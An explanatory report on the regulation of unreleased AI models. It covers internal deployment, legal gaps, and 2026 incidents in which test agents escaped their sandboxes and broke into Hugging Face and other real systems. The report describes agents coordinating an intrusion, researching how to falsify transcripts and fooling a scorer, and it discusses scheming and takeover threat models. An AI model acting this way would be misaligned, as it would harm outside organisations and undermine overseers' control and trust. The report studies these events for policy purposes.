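# Regulating what AI developers do privately with unreleased models

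## What do AI developers do with models before release?

A developer releases an AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, when it gives people outside the company access through a product, a programming interface or a download. By then the developer has trained and tested the model, and has often used it for the company's own work. Some models may never be released. An unreleased model is a trained or partly trained model that nobody outside the developer can use. Several of the world's most capable AI systems have been unreleased for part of their existence.

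Many of the main duties in European Union and United States AI law begin when a company releases, sells or offers a model to others. The weeks or months before then may fall outside the law, and how much that matters depends on what developers do in that time.

### From training to release

Development begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Legislators usually measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

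Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is an unusually well-documented case. Developers often publish a system card, which is a technical account of a new model and its test results. According to the Claude Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026), Anthropic pre-trained the model on a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.

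After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then post-train it to be a better one, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Throughout this process, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). It may also keep parallel versions, such as the "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, which had no safeguards. Anthropic used that version in some of its tests for dangerous capabilities, because refusals may hide what a model is able to do. Before release, "the model" is therefore a set of related versions, and a rule that applies to a model has to specify which of them it covers.

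Developers test models while training them. Capability tests measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safety tests examine how it behaves, such as whether it deceives users or works around restrictions. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber, weapons, manipulation and loss-of-control risks. Such testers are a limited exception to the rule that nobody outside the company can use an unreleased model.

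Staff began using the model before all of this was finished. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before opening an early version to widespread internal use. The reviewers wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and employees began using it on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release.

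Developers take different steps after using a model internally. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could, without human help, discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It therefore offered the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work. The company said its safety policy had not required this restriction. Anthropic later released another model in two versions. It released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted.

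A developer can also choose never to release a model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected a growing number of advanced systems to stay inside their companies, possibly for as long as they are in use. They pointed to two incentives: a model that can do the work of AI researchers replaces a developer's scarcest labour, and keeping it private prevents competitors from seeing it. This was a forecast, and outsiders have no way to count the models that companies keep private.

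### When use and development become the same thing

Stix and colleagues, who wrote for the safety research organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use almost the same words and separate the idea from development, the stage at which a tool does not yet do any work. On this definition a checkpoint that sits in storage or undergoes tests is still in development. Once the same checkpoint starts writing the company's code, the company has deployed it internally. (Statutes define "deployment" in their own ways, and not always so broadly.)

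The distinction between use and development works well enough for a model that answers staff questions about holiday entitlement, but badly for one that does AI research. Suppose an engineer has a model write the code that filters training data for its successor, then run experiments that compare two training methods. The same work is both use of the current model, since it performs real tasks for the company, and development of the successor. If the engineer later trains the current model on records of that work, the current model is in development again while still in use.

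Mythos Preview was in this position. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company used it widely in research, model training, security and safeguard design, and heavily for coding and generating data. Kwon and Casper attribute the resulting legal difficulty to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product and then puts it on the market. They also describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release, because how a company uses its best model today affects which models the public gets later, and how soon. This effect gives outsiders a reason to care about internal use even if every released model is safe. It also makes research exemptions hard to draw, since much of that use is research.

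### How internal versions differ from public ones

Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and set terms of use. Kwon and Casper observe that developers relax these measures inside the company because the users are known employees and the restrictions reduce performance. Researchers often work with helpful-only versions, which comply with almost any request.

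Internal and public models differ even more in their permissions. Customers reach a model through an interface that meters and logs each request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite its standing instructions. A public chatbot with the same weights can't access the company's servers, so testing it can miss the internal model's risks.

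Anthropic used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent that carried out long, multi-step tasks with little human involvement. The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* quotes the company's report that it gave the model "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models. Anthropic did not let the model manage access controls, but it concluded that limiting permissions could not by itself rule out any of the routes to harm it had studied. It also relied on monitoring and on evidence about the model's behaviour.

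Developers can also change internal models without the numbered releases that outsiders rely on to track changes. Customers build products on a particular version and expect it to stay stable, which encourages developers to number their public releases. Internal users don't need that stability, so a team can keep training a model on company data and connect it to new tools every week. An assessment made at the start of a month may be out of date by the end of it.

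Much of this picture rests on general reasoning and scattered company statements. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much is unknown about how developers organise internal use. Developers can still control models that refuse fewer requests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 on its own agents. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, of which its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002%, or one in 47,000. A second system, which reviews actions after the fact, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly the 50 most serious went to human reviewers. Most of this supervision is automated, and the volume of activity is too large for human staff to read.

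### How much of AI development AI now does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to The State of AI. The State of AI points out that this does not mean AI has taken over 80% of the engineers' jobs.

Alongside the monitoring figures, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports a broader measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into categories and graded each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, 凤凰网 reported. "Led" is the grade just below full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least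 collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. The grading is the weak point, because Claude investigated how staff had carried out the tasks and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The trend therefore deserves more trust than the exact percentage.

It is harder to tell whether all this speeds up progress. In April Anthropic attributed the unusually large gains of Mythos Preview to factors other than AI assistance, though it was less confident than for any earlier model. Some staff had believed otherwise. Another forum post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, quotes the company's finding that early claims of large research wins by the model "have not held up".

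METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, placed a small team at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

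These numbers are rough, and readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

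Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI had automated some components of the work while humans remained involved. AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In a November 29 interview covered in the same article, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here means AI systems helping researchers design, train and debug their successors.

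Both statements can be true if AI speeds up particular steps while people still limit the overall pace, but they give very different impressions. Kavukcuoglu has also disclosed that agents at the lab control part of its computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). He maintained that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. The lab has not said how much of the budget the agents control.

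Nearly all figures of this kind come from developers that chose to publish them, or from evaluators that developers chose to give access. Meanwhile, developers are already using the models. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the public learned what it could do. A law that applies only from release would not cover this earlier use.

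## Can an unreleased model harm people outside the company?

An unreleased model can harm people outside the company, as one did in July 2026. During a test at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. More than a year earlier, researchers had warned of this kind of accident and of other dangers that did not arise in July.

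### Routes to harm

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that focus on testing models just before public release, because these tests come too late for harms that begin with possessing a model or using it internally. Such tests suit cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before anybody uses the result. It still wanted developers to test before release, which can prevent much misuse by customers.

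Theft is the risk that depends least on what the model does, because someone can steal the weights even if they are sitting unused in storage. A thief who gets past the developer's security and copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR pointed out that this risk is hard to reverse, because someone can steal the weights for as long as they exist, even if the company stops using the model. METR conceded that secrecy offers a little protection, since thieves may not know what there is to steal.

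In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The report concerned use of the model, not a copy of its weights, and selected partners already had access.

Employees may already have access to a helpful-only version of the model, so an insider could misuse it without stealing it. They would need only a motive and weak supervision. METR worried about staff acting for ideological or practical reasons, and about a few individuals secretly deciding how to use very powerful systems. In the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a malicious employee could have used it to find flaws in software before its maintainers did.

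Harm can also occur when nobody intends it. An agent may go beyond its instructions because it has learned that doing so gets results, or because it has acquired a goal its developers did not want. It can harm outsiders only if it has tools and some path to their systems, and its supervisors notice too late. METR wrote that agents could sabotage AI research, copy their own weights off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them. It added that this could happen during training, before anyone has put the model to work.

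In their April 2025 primer, Stix and colleagues focused on a slower version of this danger. They used the term "scheming" to describe an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. If a company unknowingly used such a system to develop or check its successors, the system could gather resources and influence later models without detection. This requires a model that has unintended goals and can hide them, and a company that relies on the model's work without checking it closely. Outsiders might feel the effects only after the release of a later model, when the damaging steps had already happened in private. Developers now use AI heavily in their research, which creates the opportunity for this but is not evidence that any current model has such goals.

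The primer's other scenario could happen even if the model follows its instructions exactly. Stix and colleagues suggested that AI research done by AI could accelerate sharply inside one company, giving its leaders economic and political power that governments could not see. They feared that this would disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly. The company would need a very large lead, secrecy, and leaders willing to exploit both. This is the most speculative of the dangers, and the acceleration that METR later estimated at Anthropic is well below what the scenario describes. Secret capabilities can also do harm on a smaller scale. METR gave the example of a model that produces photorealistic images of any scene. People who don't know that the model exists are easier to fool because they don't know to distrust such images.

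### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. In its technical report, OpenAI described this as routine testing, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

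Two models took part in the intrusion. The main one was an internal-only research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a small number of staff used it for research. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which OpenAI sells to customers but was running here with reduced safeguards. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release", but a week later it clarified that the model was a prototype "never intended for public release". A regulatory duty that begins at release would therefore never have applied to it.

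None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Agents stuck on those 198 began looking for ways to cheat. They got around the controls, reached the internet on July 8 and shared what they found on an improvised message board. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the production systems that run its live service.

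The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of at least one machine. They also took passwords and digital keys, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data, including a file from a user's account. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also used login details already exposed online to enter four accounts on other services, and they took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider.

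Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform, and had verified that its published software was clean. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model or whose. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own test, and on July 20 it connected the test to the break-in. It publicly admitted its involvement on July 21 and published the technical report on August 26. The Decoder noted that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic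 behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same test, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. After agents overloaded an internal service on July 4, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew of. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later.

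According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the agents' communication. The company acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It had also not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved that monitor with hindsight. No person directed the attack, but people at OpenAI chose the safeguards and decided to restart the tests. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident under state law, and who is liable for the damage, are separate questions.

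METR had warned that tests before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves earlier, but in this incident the agents misbehaved during such a test. They were also not doing the company's ordinary work. A model under test is still in development under the definitions used by Stix and colleagues, so even a law that applied from internal deployment onward might have missed this incident.

The same weights would probably have been less dangerous in OpenAI's public product. OpenAI later measured how readily its models attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the public product's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Although OpenAI ran this experiment itself after the event, the result supports the view that the version inside a company can be considerably more dangerous than the version on sale.

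OpenAI shut down the family of research models by July 23. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Redwood's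 Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for around 5% of the activity.

The reviewers also revised the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI had first said the agents were trying to obtain test solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers produced that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

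Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway, while others declined. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Agents also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, although Greenblatt reported that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

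OpenAI and the reviewers agreed that the review would cover only behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 to July 13. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, the earlier events in training, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that the text disclosed every removal that was important to its conclusions.

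The reviewers therefore provide good independent evidence of what the agents did and why. The public has to rely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for the extent of the damage. Their accounts agree on the main facts, and Hugging Face had no obvious reason to play down OpenAI's part. The timeline of missed warnings comes only from OpenAI, but it had little to gain from inventing its own mistakes.

### Other incidents in 2026

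OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations across six runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. Irregular, an outside company that helps developers run such tests, had provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

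A different model was involved in each case:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, whose login details the model then used to go further into its systems. The model had considered that it might be on the real internet, but talked itself out of the idea.
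- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Only the last of these clearly involved an unreleased model, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described as not intended for general release. Anthropic has released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but did not say in its account whether it had done so before the tests. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. That is a fair reading of most of the runs but a weaker defence of the four in which Opus 4.7 kept going, and the distinction would have made little difference to the affected companies.

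Meta's case had a similar origin. During a test with Irregular, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model breached another company's systems and changed them, according to Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Irregular said that the model had not escaped from its test environment or done anything sophisticated, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta has not named the affected company, and it is unclear whether the model was unreleased at the time.

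The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because a government ran the test and Anthropic has released the model to trusted partners, the case is more relevant to testing than to unreleased models.

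OpenAI has since published a longer list, which had reached 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the newest as "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) reports that six cases OpenAI published in September involved unreleased models in training or testing. Those models hid errors, misused login details and moved files online. Not all of this behavior harmed outsiders, and the other 13 cases may include released models.

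Forlini reported that the four cases OpenAI disclosed in October involved financial, medical and government data. It is unclear whether the agents in those cases ran on unreleased models, so the cases are weaker evidence of harm from unreleased models than the Hugging Face intrusion is.

### How serious and how common?

Globaïa quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, as saying that the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would begin with the AI company itself. This view has some support, since hundreds of agents coordinated for days without permission, and on July 19 agents gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. Cotra also feared that a later group of agents might cover its tracks.

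But the agents in July were trying to pass a test. They left extensive records, and OpenAI's staff could shut them down once the staff understood what was happening. The agents showed much of the technical skill and coordination that a takeover would require, but not a lasting goal of gaining power or a serious effort to hide from people. The known damage is stolen data and login details, interference with computer systems, and the cost of repairs. None of these cases was a catastrophe, and none involved stolen weights, a malicious employee or a model secretly shaping its successors, so concern about those dangers still rests on argument.

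The frequency of such events is harder to judge. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate comes from one developer's cybersecurity tests, in which the models were told to attack something, so it can't be applied to agents doing ordinary work. An average rate also doesn't reflect how agents can influence one another. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents were drawn into the same attack through one message board. The Anthropic and Meta breaches were not independent, because both arose from the same problem with Irregular's test environment, which Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) it had resolved. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

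Incident counts also depend heavily on which companies publish incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects the companies' openness more than differences between their models. The victims are not a reliable source either. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

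OpenAI's early disclosures left out at least one incident, in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, beginning in mid-May. The public learned of this from outside researchers and a Reuters report, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose the episode because it resembled others it had already shared. Researchers also said the company's agents had reached at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. The six cases it published in September were the first under its own disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents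 going rogue*.

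## When do AI laws begin to apply to a model?

AI laws usually begin to apply to a model when its developer releases it. American lawmakers have also tried to impose duties when a company trains a model or sends its weights abroad, but a president revoked one of these rules, a governor vetoed another and the Commerce Department withdrew the third. US federal agencies now examine some models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

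### Why product law starts at the market

Under most product safety law, a manufacturer has few duties until it offers a product for sale. A kettle company, for example, designs and tests a kettle, settles on a final version and sells thousands of identical copies. The sale is a convenient starting point for the law because it is a definite event with an identifiable seller, and inspectors can buy a kettle and test it themselves. Before the sale, a faulty prototype can hurt few people except the company's own engineers, whom workplace law protects.

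This approach fits AI models poorly because it assumes that design, testing and sale are separate steps, and that the danger comes from customers' use. A company can use a model for real work while still training it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, with no customer involved.

Some industries have rules that start much earlier, and Kwon and Casper give American drug and nuclear regulation as examples. Pharmaceutical companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear sites, with real-time access to monitoring data. In both industries, regulators see what is happening while the risks are still poorly understood. So the law doesn't have to wait for a sale, but with AI it is difficult to find an earlier event that is as easy to recognise.

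### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treat internal deployment: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found the same three gaps in all four, to different degrees.

One gap is unclear scope. A law may exempt research without defining where research ends, or its definition of deployment may leave out internal use. Even the California and New York laws, which expressly mention internal use, attach some duties to models that a company uses "extensively" internally, without defining "extensively".

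The rules also tend to require assessments at fixed moments, such as before deployment or once a quarter, and an internal model can change a lot between them. Kwon and Casper point out that if the company treats each change as minor, no single change triggers a new disclosure. There may also never be a clear moment of internal deployment, because staff often start by experimenting with a model and gradually come to rely on it. Companies can choose to create such a moment, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

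The last gap, regulators' lack of information, is the hardest to close. Customers, researchers and competitors can examine a model without the company's cooperation only after it is released. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes its authority over a company before demanding documents, but with an internal model, the facts that would establish this authority, such as the computing power used in training, are in those documents. New York's registration requirement helps officials identify the companies, but not the models they run internally.

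Better drafting could fix much of the first problem and some of the second. It would help less with the third, because even a clear duty has little effect if officials cannot tell when a company has broken it. Kwon and Casper compared legal texts, one of them only a bill, when regulators had barely begun to enforce the others. Their study can show which questions the rules leave open, but not how regulators or courts will settle them.

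### Duties that begin at release

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to a company only once it uses the technology to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering such services to the mainland public. A model that only employees use is therefore exempt, however capable it is, although other Chinese laws on data and security still apply.

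A duty that starts at release can still affect how a company trains a model. Under the Chinese measures, a provider of a service to the public must have used lawful sources of training data, so only a company that hopes to launch a public product has to think about the rules during training.

In *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, whether a duty covers an unreleased model depends on which defined term the duty uses. The bill defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Its definition of a "critical safety incident", however, includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of the model, and some cases in which the model deceives its own developer, all of which can happen before release.

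### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The bill in Kwon and Casper's comparison is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. It combines a duty that begins very early with a ban that begins at release.

The duty falls on anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". An advanced system is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company becomes a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run". Covered developers must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, give the department materials that may include the system's code, training data and weights.

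The bill bans anyone from deploying an advanced system without first meeting that duty. But it defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that keeps its model to itself cannot break the ban. Kwon and Casper concluded that the bill had no enforcement mechanism for such a model.

That conclusion goes too far, because the next subsection sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating either the ban or the duty to take part. A developer that refused to hand over the weights of a purely internal model could therefore face a fine of at least $365 million a year. But the government would lose its strongest leverage, the power to keep a product off the market.

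A larger weakness, which Kwon and Casper also identify, is that the duty to hand over materials begins only when officials ask. The bill does not require developers to register or declare their models, so officials might learn about an internal model only from a whistleblower or a later release. A company could also argue that a model it uses only for its own research is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce."

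Suppose S.2938 had been law in July 2026 and OpenAI had used more than 10^26 operations to train the research model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI would have been a covered developer before the training run started. The Department of Energy could have asked for the weights, but only if it knew or suspected that the model existed. The bill does not require developers to report incidents, and it gives no one the power to halt a test.

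S.2938 would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan with proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring could reveal undeclared large training runs. But the bill requires only the proposals, so the monitoring itself would need further legislation or rules.

### Duties that begin with training

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied at an earlier stage of a model's development than any of these bills. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These were large, general models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety, for example by making biological weapons easier to build.

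Companies had to report any "ongoing or planned" training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the weights, how they secured them, and how the models performed in tests for dangerous behaviour. These requirements applied whether or not a model was released. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

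The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days (real training runs are less efficient and take longer). Officials would therefore have known which companies were able to train a covered model, even if a company failed to report the training. Officials would not get this kind of information under S.2938.

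The order required companies to report planned training, but its interim threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, wording that doesn't fit a model whose training hasn't started. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a clearer rule, under which companies would report every quarter on large training runs planned for the next six months. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, by the law firm Linklaters, notes that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department had not finalised its rule by then. The order required companies to tell the government about training, but not to get permission before starting it.

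California's legislature went further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place, make sure it could fully shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol.

SB 1047 would have imposed further duties, including assessing whether the model could cause critical harm, before the developer used the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, or made it available to others. Both training and internal use would therefore have triggered duties. If Mythos Preview had met the size and cost thresholds, Anthropic would have had to meet these further duties before its staff began ordinary work with the model. It is less clear whether they would have applied before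 the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test that OpenAI could have described as reasonable evaluation. The duties triggered by training, including being able to shut the model down, would still have applied.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main stated objection was about model size more than timing. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Any rule that counts operations has this weakness. A developer knows its computing budget before training starts, so the threshold is easy to apply, but the budget only roughly predicts what the finished model will be able to do.

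### Duties that begin when weights move

A third approach, based on export control, regulates the weights themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Framework. With some exceptions, companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, again those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not control published weights.

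The rule applied to transfers, so it could cover a model that no customer had ever used. Copying an unreleased checkpoint to a data centre in another country could have required a licence, but training and using the same model inside the United States would not have. The rule was designed to keep powerful models from foreign rivals, and it offered little protection against an accident at home. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

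Officials have since used export controls against individual models. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, the same bureau sent Anthropic an export-control directive in mid-June 2026 that forced it to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Anthropic had already released both, so the episode shows how quickly the government can act against a released model, but it is weaker evidence that officials would act against one they had never heard of.

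### US federal review before release

The federal government learns about unreleased models most directly through agreements with developers, so it sees only what they agree to provide. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for national security risks. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so the tests come closer to showing what a model can do inside the company.

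On June 2 President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, the section containing these provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, including for their development.

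The order does apply before release in one respect, because a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. However, coverage depends on cyber skill, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help design biological weapons or automate AI research might not qualify.

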